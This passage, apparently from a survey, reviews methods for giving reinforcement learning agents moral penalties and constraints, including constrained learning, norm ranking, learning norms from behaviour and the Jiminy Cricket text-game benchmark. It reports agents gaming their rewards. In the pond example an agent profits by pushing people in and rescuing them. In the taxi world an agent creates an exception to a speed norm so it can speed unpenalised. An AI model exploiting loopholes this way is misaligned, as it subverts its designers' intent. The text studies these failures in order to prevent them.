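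A potential of −5 for having someone in the water would stop the agent from gaining points by repeatedly pushing people in and rescuing them, but it would also remove the incentive to rescue a person who fell in by accident. If the agent left that person there, the potential would return to 0 at the end of the episode and the agent would get its 5 points anyway. The designer can instead make the penalty for causing the danger larger than the reward for the rescue. With a penalty of 10 for pushing, the agent loses 7 points overall if it pushes someone in and rescues them, but still gains 4 points, after the deduction for acting, if it rescues someone who fell in. The agent might still gain by leaving a fence broken so that more people fall in, unless the penalty also covers harm the agent allows.

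### Computing a weight that is large enough

In the gate example it was easy to see that λ had to exceed 4. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for computing the threshold in any small environment whose workings the designer knows. They use three rewards:

- R₀, the task reward.
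- R_N, the normative reward, which is negative when the agent breaks a norm and otherwise 0.
- R_E, the evaluative reward, which is positive when the agent does something praiseworthy and otherwise 0.

Each policy has an expected discounted total for each reward, written V₀, V_N and V_E. A policy is ethical if no other policy has a higher V_N or a higher V_E. An ethical policy is ethical-optimal if it has the highest V₀ of all ethical policies. An ethical-optimal agent therefore does as well at its task as it can without giving up any moral value. The definition keeps the two moral rewards separate so that an agent can't count as ethical just because its good deeds outnumber its offences.

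The agent learns from the combined reward R₀ + λ(R_N + R_E). Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that if at least one ethical policy exists, some finite λ makes every policy that maximizes this reward ethical-optimal. A finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Each unethical one has less moral value than the ethical-optimal policy, so a large enough λ outweighs any extra task value it has. The largest λ needed for any of these policies is enough for all of them.

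The smallest sufficient weight can be found by plotting each policy as a point, with its task value on one axis and its moral value, V_N + V_E, on the other. The policies that are best for some weight form the convex hull, the outer edge of these points, which an algorithm called Convex Hull Value Iteration computes. As λ rises, the best policy moves along this edge towards higher moral value. The last move is from the policy with the second-highest moral value on the edge to the ethical-optimal one, so the designer only has to compare those two to find the weight.

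Their worked environment is the public civility game. Two agents walk along a small grid to their destinations, and rubbish blocks the path of the one on the left, which is the learner. It can push the rubbish aside, where it may hit the other agent, or push it to a wastebasket. The learner gets 20 points for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. Hitting the other agent costs 10 moral points, and putting the rubbish in a basket earns 10. The discount factor is 0.7. Three policies lie on the relevant part of the hull:

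| Policy | Task value | Moral value | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: pushes the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Ethical: takes the rubbish to a basket | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The length of each route determines its task value. Three steps at −1 followed by the 20 points give a value of 4.67, so the unethical policy takes four steps, while the ethical policy takes six. The regimented policy's values are halfway between those of the six-step route and those of a five-step route that earns no moral points. This is consistent with a policy that reacts to the other agent, which has a 50% chance of standing still at the start.

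Moving from the regimented to the ethical policy lowers task value by 1.43 − 0.59 = 0.84 and raises moral value by 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2, so the threshold for the moral weight λ is 0.84/1.2 = 0.7. This is calculated like the argmax threshold in the lamp example, but with whole policies instead of single actions. Comparing the ethical policy with the unethical one would give a weight of only 0.55, at which the agent would follow the regimented policy. With λ = 0.71 and epsilon-greedy Q-learning, the agent learned the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, later applied the method to a conversational agent that conducts surveys inside a game, and it learned to ask its questions respectfully.

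The threshold weight of 0.7 depends on the scale of the moral rewards. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) uses the same game with moral rewards of 1 instead of 10, which raises the threshold to 7. The paper still reports a weight of 0.71 for the training run, which belongs to the old scale. With the smaller moral rewards, the agent would need a weight above 5.2 even to stop following the unethical policy. The threshold also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, it would be only about 0.36 for the same three routes.

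### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem requires that an ethical policy exists, meaning a single policy that both follows norms as well as possible and acts in the most praiseworthy way. In the pond example, an agent earns the most praise by repeatedly pushing people in and rescuing them. If pushing people in breaks a norm, no policy meets both conditions, so the theorem does not apply. If no norm forbids it, this behaviour counts as ethical. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also exclude moral dilemmas, in which norms contradict each other.

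The moral rewards must be correct too, which requires deciding when a norm applies. For instance, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may be allowed to turn right if it is safe. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a theorem prover to make this decision. A program translates the current situation and the norms, including their exceptions, into deontic logic, a formal language for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. If the prover can derive that an action is forbidden, the agent is punished for taking it. Neufeld tested this in a version of *Pac-Man* whose norms require "benevolence". A linear weight and a method that ranks avoiding violations above scoring points led to the same best policy, whatever the size of the punishment. However, the quality of the prover's conclusions depends on the norms people write for it. Vishwanath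 and colleagues argue that researchers should now accept as established that multi-objective and constrained learning can produce much ethical behaviour, and should concentrate on how to represent ethics in the objectives and constraints.

Computing the hull requires a full model of the environment, including the probability of every outcome. A designer with such a model can find the ethical-optimal policy without the weight, because that policy is one of the points on the hull. The weight is useful for setting up an environment in which other agents, who don't have the model, will learn that policy.

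Finally, the guarantee covers only the policy that is best under the combined reward, so it applies only once the agent has learned that policy and follows it by argmax. The agent may still throw rubbish at its neighbour while it is learning, or later if it explores or chooses actions by softmax.

### Policies that no weight selects

A large enough moral weight will always make the ethical-optimal policy score highest, because no policy has a higher moral value. But a compromise between task and moral value may not score highest under any weight. Suppose three policies have task and moral values of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With weight λ they score 10, 10λ and 4 + 4λ. The third beats the first only if λ is above 1.5, and beats the second only if λ is below about 0.67. No weight meets both conditions, so the agent never chooses the third policy.

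The straight line between the first two policies passes through (5, 5), and the third policy lies below it, inside the hull. An agent that tossed a coin before each episode to choose between the first two would average (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both counts. If only averages matter, nothing is lost by leaving out the third policy. But suppose each episode involves a different patient, and the moral value measures how well that patient fares. The coin toss leaves half the patients with nothing, while the third policy gives every patient 4. A designer could reasonably prefer the third policy, but a weighted sum of averages cannot represent that preference.

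### Caps on harm and weights that adjust themselves

If the designer sets a cap, d, on expected harm, an algorithm has to find the weight. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, give a standard version. The agent learns from the reward r − λc, where c is the number of violations at that step. After each update of the policy, the algorithm measures the average number of violations per episode, C, and changes the weight:

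λ ← λ + κ(C − d)

Here κ is a step size, and the algorithm keeps λ between 0 and a set maximum. A weight that changes in this way is called a Lagrange multiplier.

In the gate example, let the cap d be 0.2 harmful acts per episode and κ be 0.1. At λ = 0 the agent does harm in every episode, so λ rises by 0.08 per update and reaches 4 after 50 updates. When λ is just above 4, the agent goes round and does no harm, so λ falls by 0.02 per update until the agent opens the gate again. In the long run the agent does harm in a fifth of episodes, which is the cap, and averages 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 points per episode.

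The multiplier settles at 4 because the agent gains 4 more points from one harmful act than from going round. If all the points in the game doubled, the multiplier would settle at 8 and the agent would still keep to the cap, whereas a fixed weight of 5 would no longer deter the harmful act. With a cap of 0, the multiplier never falls, so once it is just above 4 it stays there and the agent does no more harm.

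Requiring a minimum average moral value does not select the (4, 4) policy either. Suppose the minimum is 4. An agent that follows the first policy in 60% of episodes and the second in 40% averages (6, 4), which meets the requirement and earns more reward than the third policy. Singh and colleagues argue more generally that a Lagrangian method still uses a weighted sum of averages, so it has the same limits as a fixed weight.

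### Judging each episode separately

Singh and colleagues score each episode before taking the average. Let G be an episode's totals for task reward and violations, and let u be a function that turns those totals into a single score. Their method uses E[u(G)], the average of the episodes' scores, instead of the usual u(E[G]), the score of the average totals. The two are equal if u is a weighted sum, but with other choices of u, E[u(G)] can rule out making up for a bad episode with good ones.

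In their version, task reward counts only while the episode stays within a budget of violations. With a budget of one, an episode with one violation keeps 99.8% of its task reward and an episode with two keeps 0.2%. Each violation also subtracts one point. If the (4, 4) example similarly counted task reward only in episodes with a moral value of at least 4, the third policy would score 4 and the other two 0.

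The agent still needs a reward at every step, so the algorithm gives it the change in u since the previous step. With no discounting, these changes add up to the score of the whole episode because the intermediate values cancel, as potential-based terms do over a loop. The agent also has to observe its running totals, because the best action after one violation may differ from the best action after none.

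They compared the methods in *Craftax*, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights monsters, and counted acts such as killing harmless animals as violations. The methods were indistinguishable in average return and average violations, but differed in the worst tenth of episodes. With a budget of one violation and similar average returns, agents trained episode by episode averaged 1.04 violations in those episodes, agents with a Lagrange multiplier 1.14, and agents with a fixed weight 2.20. Judging each episode separately was thus clearly better than using a fixed weight, but only slightly better than using the multiplier.

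### Obligations written in logic

A designer can also state the constraint as an obligation in deontic logic. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) simulates a drone that carries hazardous material to a hospital in high wind. The shortest route passes a playground. The designer leaves the drone's reward as it is and adds an obligation that, with a probability of at least 0.75, the drone never enters the playground. Unlike the expected harm in the usual constrained problem, this probability is not discounted, so a harm many steps ahead counts in full.

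They start from the policy with the highest expected reward, 142, which almost always breaks the obligation, and compare ways of correcting it. The first is to mix it with the most cautious policy, the one most likely to avoid the playground, using the same averaging formula as Mujtaba and colleagues. As the share of the reward-seeking policy grew, the expected reward at first fell, and recovered only after that share passed about 40%. Averaging two good routes can therefore produce a policy worse than either. No mixture that met the obligation earned more than the most cautious policy on its own.

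The second method changes the policy in small steps that serve reward and the obligation equally. It ended with a probability of nearly 1 and an expected reward just below 110, so it was more cautious than the obligation required. The third method steps towards the obligation while the probability is below 0.75 and towards reward otherwise, much like a moral weight that switches between very large and zero. It held the probability near 0.75 and reached an expected reward of almost 120.

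Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also trained agents in 24 random grid worlds behind a shield that blocked any action that would break the obligation. When the agents adjusted their policies only for reward, they never broke the obligation during training, but they didn't learn to meet it on their own. Without the shield, their policies would have met it with an average probability below 0.2.

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) build an obligation into policy improvement. This standard method goes through the states one by one and switches to a better action wherever it finds one. Their version considers only actions that keep the probability of meeting the obligation high enough. They prove that it ends with a policy that meets the obligation, and that no permitted change in a single state can improve this policy.

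Ordinary policy improvement finds the best policy overall, but this version may not. Reaching a better policy can require changing the policy in two states at once, when either change alone would break the obligation or lower the reward. In a six-state grid world, where the agent needed at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without entering a hazard, the algorithm stopped at an inferior policy. Adding random choices among the permitted actions helped, but even at the best setting the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

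## Experiments in simulated worlds with known rules

Moral terms are easiest to test in small simulated worlds, because the experimenter writes the rules and can count every violation. Most of these worlds are grids in which the agent moves one square at a time. The experiments differ mainly in the source of the moral term, which may be ordinary behaviour, demonstrations, corrections from a judge or a written list of norms.

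### A moral term from ordinary behaviour

Writing down every norm a robot might need is slow. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) proposes estimating the moral term from data on human behavior. The designer of a shopping robot would specify a reward only for shopping, and the moral term would come from data on people walking, jogging or wandering about. The method, called ethics shaping, assumes that most people behave ethically whatever their goals.

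It first turns the recorded choices into a human policy, P_human, using the formula by which Griffith and colleagues combined a teacher's labels. Every recorded choice counts as a "right" label. It then compares this policy with P_agent, the softmax of the agent's action values. The size of the moral term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

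D = Σ P_agent(a|s) ln [ P_agent(a|s) / P_human(a|s) ]

The action determines whether the agent gains or loses by this amount:

- If people almost never take the action and the agent is likelier to take it than they are, the agent loses c₁D.
- If people nearly always take the action and the agent is less likely to, the agent gains c₂D.
- In all other cases the term is zero.

The designer sets c₁, c₂ and the thresholds for "almost never" and "nearly always". Suppose in the lamp example people steal 1% of the time, ask 90% and wait 9%, while the agent steals 71% of the time. D is then about 2.6. With thresholds of 5% and 80%, the agent loses 2.6c₁ when it steals, gains 2.6c₂ when it asks, and neither loses nor gains when it waits. The penalty stops once the agent steals less often than people do.

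D depends on how far the agent's habits in a situation differ from people's, not on how serious the act is. If people commit murder and jump queues equally rarely in otherwise identical situations, the method penalizes both equally.

### Milk, cats and lost pedestrians

Wu and Lin tested the method in three tasks, using SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. In *Grab a Milk*, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk, earning 20 points on arrival and losing 1 for every other step. Sixteen babies are on the floor, five of them crying. Crossing a quiet baby's square hurts the baby, and crossing a crying baby's square comforts it, but neither affects the task reward. There are 48,620 shortest routes, each 18 steps long, so the robot has many ways to avoid quiet babies and comfort crying ones while losing little task reward. Over 1,000 runs, robots trained with ethics shaping crossed fewer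 quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than robots trained without it, and they learned almost as quickly. They also comforted more than the simulated people in the data, because the bonuses spread back to earlier steps and the robots learned routes that passed several crying babies.

In *Driving and Avoiding*, a car overtakes traffic on a five-lane road where wounded cats lie in some lanes. The car loses 20 points for a collision and gains 0.5 for driving straight. Over 150 runs, ethics shaping significantly reduced the number of cats hit, with no significant change in collisions or total reward. *Driving and Rescuing* replaces the cats with elderly people with dementia, whom the car rescues by driving to them. With ethics shaping, the car rescued significantly more people and had about as many collisions as without it, but its total reward was slightly lower because reaching people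 takes extra lane changes. Wu and Lin plot these effects as learning curves and give no summary figures. Their results are for the best settings of the learning rate and weights, so a designer who picked the weights without trying several might do worse.

### Is common behaviour a guide to right behaviour?

These tasks don't test the assumption that most people behave ethically, because Wu and Lin generated the human data themselves. In *Grab a Milk*, their simulated people walk at random but obey the rules about babies 95% of the time. In *Driving and Avoiding*, the simulated drivers put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding cars. Wu and Lin intended the cats to stand for injured people, among others. Taken literally, though, the rule means that drivers should risk a crash to spare a cat, and ethics shaping would pass that priority on to the agent.

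With real data, the assumption would have to hold in each situation separately. Wu and Lin treat each recorded choice as a label that is right 95% of the time, so by Griffith and colleagues' formula each extra choice of an action multiplies its odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If six of ten drivers on a stretch of road break the speed limit and four keep to it, the odds for speeding are 19², or 361 to 1, and the human policy gives keeping to the limit a probability of only 0.3%. The method would therefore penalize an agent for obeying the limit. It would also penalize stopping to help someone who had collapsed if seven of ten passers-by walked on.

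Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, raises a related objection to learning norms from behaviour, which is that common behaviour need not reflect a norm. People who take the lift to the tenth floor, for example, are not obeying a norm against using the stairs. Wu and Lin guard against this by collecting data from people with many different goals, so that habits tied to one goal matter less. This doesn't help with wrongs that are common whatever people's goals are, such as speeding.

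### Switching between two policies in Pac-Man

Demonstrations chosen to show good behaviour avoid some of these problems. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) used demonstrations in which Pac-Man never eats a ghost. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to these, which looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. The game gives 10 points for a dot and 200 for eating a frightened ghost. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), which criticizes the method on philosophical grounds, reports the learned values as about +0.0028 for a dot and −0.234 for a frightened ghost. Under the learned reward, eating a frightened ghost therefore cancels the reward from about 83 dots instead of adding the equivalent of 20.

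Noothigattu and colleagues trained one policy on the game score and another on the learned reward. At each step, a contextual bandit picks one of the two to control Pac-Man. This simple learner sees a description of the situation, estimates the reward from each option, and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. The bandit's own reward mixes the game score and the learned reward, with a trade-off setting between 0 and 1 that fixes the learned reward's share. They found that Pac-Man ate many ghosts at settings up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22, so the setting acts almost as a switch, much like the argmax threshold for the lamp.

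They don't use the demonstrated policy all the time because demonstrators may be good at showing what to avoid but mediocre at scoring, and may not cover every part of the game. The bandit also makes it easy to see which policy is in control. Unlike the averaging that Mujtaba and colleagues use, it gives the score-seeking policy no influence on steps assigned to the demonstrated policy. If the bandit switches at the right moments, the probability of eating a ghost can fall to zero. If it switches too late, the demonstrated policy may already have no harmless move. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) describes a later method that extracts a minimal set of constraints from the demonstrations instead of choosing between two policies.

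*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) lets the agent learn the trade-off setting by asking which of two runs is better, so that no one has to choose the setting directly. In the paper's *Emergency* world, six lost people wait on a 6-by-6 grid, and the agent earns 0.1 points for each step it spends at a fire extinguisher. The agent first learned the value of rescuing people from 50 demonstrations. It then asked for comparisons, and the answers always favoured the run that saved more people, with extinguisher time as the tie-breaker. After 10 answers the agent consistently saved everyone but neglected the fire, and after 25 its behaviour closely matched the preferences. A program gave both the demonstrations and the answers, so the experiment did not test the method with people who disagree or make mistakes.

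### Obligations in place of a moral reward

The methods so far combine moral and task rewards numerically. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built an agent that keeps them separate. The agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. It might knock people off the bridge on the way, and people who fall into the water drown unless the agent rescues them.

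A reward for this world might give 1 point for the delivery and 1 for rescuing everyone, and subtract 1 for pushing someone into the water. With equal weights and no discounting, making the delivery but pushing one person in totals 0, the same as making no delivery.

Dargasz's agent uses rules that link facts to obligations. If someone is in the water, the agent has to rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it must not push them off. Each rule is a default, so it holds unless a higher-priority rule overrides it. To avoid pushing people, the agent can use a shield that blocks dangerous moves, and to rescue someone, it can follow a policy trained for rescues. If no obligation applies, it continues its delivery.

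The size of the delivery reward therefore doesn't affect whether the agent attempts a rescue. A large enough moral weight could have the same effect, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved, but it would have to grow with the delivery reward. The reason-based agent also handles conflicts between obligations differently. Suppose an agent can reach a drowning person only by risking a collision on the bridge. With a weighted reward, its decision depends on the sizes of the moral rewards, the discount factor and the chance of a collision, whereas the reason-based agent decides according to which obligation has priority and can report the reason for its choice.

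If the agent ignores a drowning person, a moral judge tells it that it had a reason to act, and the agent adds the missing rule. That rule applies wherever someone is drowning. With a moral reward, a designer would instead have to change the numbers and retrain the agent. In the first experiments, the prototype learned its rules from this feedback and acted on them. The judge was itself a rule-based program, so the agent was recovering rules that Dargasz had already written. Dargasz also discusses how the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. If rescue always outranks not pushing people, the agent would endanger someone on the bridge even for a rescue that is very unlikely to succeed.

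### Ranked norms and five learners

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, rank norms as well, but turn the ranking back into weights. Their benchmark has 98 grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill people unless someone intervenes. For each norm, a policy gets a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and the weight of each higher norm is

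(the sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

With β = 0.01, the two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and a third norm ranked above them would have a weight of 20,200. An improvement of 0.01 on a higher norm therefore outweighs any combined improvement on all the lower ones. The overall score is the weighted average across the norms.

In one scenario, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes that person in front of the trolley. The overall scores depend on which of two norms ranks first:

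| Action | Deaths | Score if "do no personal harm" ranks first | Score if "minimize deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Pulling the lever saves two lives, but under the first ranking it adds only 0.002 to the score. An agent can therefore score close to 1 while failing completely on the lower-ranked norms.

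Rosen and colleagues tested a random policy and four learners. The basic learner is PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, trained on task reward alone. A second version of PPO adds reward shaping, and a third uses a Lagrange multiplier. The remaining learner, constrained policy optimization (CPO), restricts each update to keep the expected cost under a cap. Across the 14 combinations of scenario and ranking for which they list scores, the results were:

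| Learner | Mean score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with shaped reward | 0.91 | 0.786 | 0.996 |
| CPO | 0.74 | 0.470 | 0.906 |
| Random policy | 0.45 | 0.051 | 0.955 |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.764 |
| PPO on task reward only | 0.23 | 0.019 | 0.520 |

Reward shaping scored highest in all 14. The random policy beat the Lagrangian learner in 13 of them, probably in part because an agent moving at random rarely pushes anyone. The shaped and Lagrangian learners use the same kind of moral cost, so the gap between them probably reflects how heavily each weighted that cost during training. Rosen and colleagues call the shaping "expert", and a worse choice of λ could have led to much lower scores. The scores also exclude task reward, so they don't show how much of the task the shaped agent gave up.

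One limitation is that the training penalty for breaking a norm about a type of action, such as pushing people, applies only once per episode, although any further deaths still count under the norm about minimizing harm. Another limitation, which Rosen and colleagues acknowledge, is that a strict ranking cannot represent two norms of equal force.

### An agent that earns its own exemption

Real norms have exceptions, and an exact penalty has to account for them. In Alcaraz's pipeline, different parties supply arguments about whether a norm applies. For example, a taxi company can argue that taxis may stop on the road, and the traffic authority can reply that there is a parking space nearby. A program works out which arguments survive and gives the agent a violation signal only if the norm still applies. The agent learns expected violations and expected reward separately, then chooses the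 action with the highest expected reward among those with the fewest expected violations.

In a 10-by-10 taxi world, this agent scored 77 of the 79 points it could have earned within the norms, and it committed no violations. Alcaraz then removed the time penalty for driving without a passenger. In this world, a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, and a late taxi may exceed the speed limit. The agent learned to wait until evening to collect its passenger so that it could speed, and it again committed no violations.

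Alcaraz uses the term norm avoidance for cases where the agent brings about an exception to a norm and then uses it to do what the norm was meant to prevent. A larger penalty would not help, because the agent never incurs the penalty. Alcaraz argues that the designers of earlier penalty-based methods mostly overlooked such loopholes.

The proposed remedy is for the agent to learn how likely each action is to create an exception to a norm. If the agent chooses an action that makes an exception more likely than an available alternative would, it is responsible for the exception, and later departures from the norm count against it. Alcaraz tested this in six small decision problems. In one, a tram waits for extra passengers and then speeds because it is late. An agent that only maximized reward behaved correctly in one of the six problems, while agents using three versions of the remedy behaved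 correctly in four, five and all six.

The perfect result depends on how one case is judged. In it, a household that gives energy to its neighbours gains permission to buy more from the national grid. Alcaraz counts the purchase as legitimate because sharing was a worthwhile goal in itself, but notes that anyone who disagrees should prefer the version that solved five.

### Average harm and the worst episodes

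Even with an exact count of violations, the choice of summary matters. Singh and colleagues trained agents in *Craftax* for a billion steps each and then examined about 2,400 episodes per method. In the dilemma about killing harmless animals, an agent trained without any moral term killed at least one in 95% of episodes. The table compares three agents with similar returns:

| Training method | Average return | Kills per 1,000 steps | Episodes with a kill | Episodes with two or more |
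|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged per episode, budget of one | 34.2 | 1.7 | 56% | 0.4% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 34.3 | 1.6 | 48% | 1.3% |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 3.0 | 76% | 13.8% |

The first two agents killed at nearly the same average rate, but the agent with the multiplier exceeded one kill about three times as often. The agent judged per episode had more episodes with a kill, but it almost always stopped once it had used its budget.

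Singh and colleagues estimate that a kill earns the agent about 2.5 points of game reward. Both the fixed weight and the per-episode method subtract about 1 point for the first kill, so it is a net gain under either. A second kill loses the agent nearly all of the episode's reward under the per-episode method, but only another point under the fixed weight. The fixed-weight agent killed almost twice as often overall, so its worse episodes partly reflect a weaker deterrent.

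In a second dilemma, the agent was allowed to cut up to eight units of wood per episode, and each unit beyond that was a violation. At similar returns, the agent that was judged per episode averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, compared with 3.73 for the agent with the multiplier. It had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with the multiplier. This evidence is weaker because Singh and colleagues matched the agents on return, not on average violations, and one of the training runs failed.

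They argue that averages are misleading when harm cannot be undone, because good conduct in one episode does not restore a creature killed in another. That is true, but using an average number of deaths does not require assuming otherwise. If every death is equally bad, the total harm is the average per episode multiplied by the number of episodes, however the deaths are spread across them.

The worst episodes matter when harms in the same place make each other worse. Suppose each episode takes place in a different forest, which recovers from losing one extra tree but dies if it loses five. One agent cuts one extra tree in half of its forests, and another cuts five in a tenth of them. Both average half an extra tree per forest, but only the second agent kills forests, and replanting elsewhere will not bring them back. The worst episodes also matter if the people in each episode are entitled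 to a limit on the harm they suffer, because an average cannot show whether the agent kept to that limit. As Singh and colleagues accept, the average is the right measure for something like a power budget, where using less in one period makes up for using too much in another.

### Exact scores for rules that people wrote

When the rules are known, researchers can trace a result to its cause. The per-episode agent in *Craftax* could see its running total of violations, which might have explained its better record. Singh and colleagues gave a fixed-weight agent the same information, but its worst episodes did not improve. They also retrained the per-episode agents on different hardware, and the returns of the strictest ones stayed within 0.3 points.

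However, the scores are exact only relative to the rule. A third *Craftax* dilemma forbids unprovoked attacks and treats killing any hostile creature more than five tiles away as unprovoked, even if it was shooting at the agent. The game records only the first kill of each type of creature, so Singh and colleagues had to write a separate detector to count kills.

The agents in these worlds also don't have to notice for themselves that a moral question has come up. In MoralityGym, the agent receives the position, type and number of everyone on the tracks. Dargasz's agent receives a label when someone is drowning. A robot on a real bridge would have to infer this from sensor data, and if it mistook the drowning person for a swimmer, its rescue rule would never apply.

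## Moral penalties in text adventure games

An agent in a text adventure needs some way to judge from the text alone whether a command would be wrong, whereas in a grid world the experimenter can tell the agent directly that someone is drowning. The main test of this is Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 annotated games that Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021. The games come from Infocom, a leading publisher of text adventures in the 1980s, and contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects.

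The games' scoring often conflicts with ordinary morality. One scene awards 3 points for squeezing a lizard to death, while another awards nothing for helping an old man. The player loses 10 points for torturing a princess and the same number for searching a pile of leaves. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of rewarded actions are immoral, but this figure leaves out the many immoral actions that the games neither reward nor punish.

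### The labels and the three measures

Each label records whether an act is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Lying and trespassing are grade 1, theft and injury grade 2, and killing a person grade 3. A failed attempt counts one grade lower, so attempted theft is grade 1. Two annotators who labelled 42 scenarios separately agreed on the full label 95% of the time. Crowdworkers who later judged such acts in context matched the full label only 24% of the time, so other people may not share the annotators' judgements.

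Hendrycks and colleagues report three measures:

- **Immorality** is the sum of the severity grades of all wrongs against others in an episode. Two thefts and a lie score 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.
- **Percent Completion** is the share of the remaining points that the agent earns. An agent that starts with 100 of 350 points and finishes with 110 has completed 10/250, or 4%.
- **Relative Immorality** is Immorality divided by Percent Completion, which is the harm done for each percent of progress.

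Relative Immorality divides an agent's harm by its progress, to allow for the fact that an agent that gets further may have to do more harm. However, the ratio depends on when the episode ends. The agents earned most of their points early but did harm at a nearly constant rate, so stopping the same agent sooner would have given it a better ratio. The ratio is also unstable when progress is close to zero. An agent that started 60% of the way through the games and chose actions at random scored 11.66, mainly because it completed only 0.15% of what remained. Harm and progress are therefore more informative as separate measures.

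### How the agent picks a command

On each turn, the agent goes through five steps:

1. A language model proposes a list of commands. The model is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with further training on transcripts of people playing hundreds of other text games.
2. A neural network estimates the action value of each command from the text of the situation and the text of the command. It learns these values from the game score by Q-learning.
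3. A classifier reads each command as a short sentence, such as "I take lamp.", and returns a score for how immoral it is. The classifier is RoBERTa-large, another language model, trained on everyday moral judgements from a dataset called ETHICS.
4. If the score is above 0.39, the agent subtracts 10 from the command's value.
5. The agent samples a command by softmax. If the game gives its stock reply to nonsense, the agent tries the highest-valued remaining command, and continues down the list until one works.

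When a command was nonsensical, the original version of the agent, called CALM, picked another at random from the rest of the list, which would have ignored any moral penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues had the agent take the highest-valued command instead because it learned faster that way.

In the third step, the classifier receives the command but not the situation, so "I take lamp." gets the same score whether the lamp belongs to the player or to a neighbour. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the classifier on commands generated along the expert walkthroughs. Given one immoral and one harmless command, it rated the immoral one as worse about 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They set the threshold at 0.39 so that the classifier would wrongly flag 10% of harmless commands. On a list of forty mostly harmless commands, the agent would lose about four harmless options each turn.

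The paper leaves one detail of the method unclear, which is whether the penalty also enters the target that the network learns from. If it does, the target becomes

r + γ max [ Q(s′,a′) − λm(s′,a′) ]

Subtracting λm(s,a) from both sides of the resulting equation for Q shows that Q − λm satisfies the ordinary Q-learning equation with the reward r − λm. The method would then have the same optimal policy as reward shaping with a weight of 10, but the penalty would also take effect before the agent had learned anything. If the target leaves the penalty out, the agent values each command as if it will afterwards do whatever scores best, even if that causes harm, as in the gate example. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the learning as "standard Q-learning", which suggests that they left the penalty out.

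### What the penalties changed

Each agent trained for 15,000 steps in every game from five starting points, with at most 100 actions per episode. The table shows averages over the last 50 episodes of training, with the random agent and expert walkthroughs for comparison.

| Agent | Immorality | Percent Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the list | 2.75 | 0.88 |
| No moral term | 3.13 | 3.68 |
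| Classifier, 10 off the action value | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Classifier, 10 × graded score off the action value | 2.42 | 3.08 |
| Oracle, 10 off the action value | 0.13 | 3.52 |
| Classifier, 0.5 off the reward | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Oracle, 0.5 off the reward | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100 |

The classifier penalty reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The random agent did 88% as much harm as the trained agent while making less than a quarter of the progress, so most of the trained agent's harm probably didn't come from pursuing points. This helps explain why the penalty barely reduced progress. The language model proposes many commands such as hitting people and taking their things, and an agent trying out commands will do some of these for no gain. In these experiments, the penalty mostly prevented pointless harm, so the results are much weaker evidence about whether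 an agent would give up a large reward to avoid doing wrong.

Replacing the classifier with the oracle reduced Immorality from 1.90 to 0.13. The penalty and the selection rule stayed the same, so the classifier's errors account for nearly all the harm that remained when it was used. The penalty applies only to actions the classifier flags, so even a weight of 10 cannot prevent a theft it misses.

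The oracle penalty lowered average completion by only 0.16 percentage points, but its effect varied between games. In *Zork I*, where some early rewards are for breaking into a house and stealing, completion fell from 5.32% to 2.57%. In *Zork III* it rose from 12.19% to 15.47%. The oracle agent did the most harm in *Witness*, where Immorality was still 1.06, presumably because its list often contained no harmless action.

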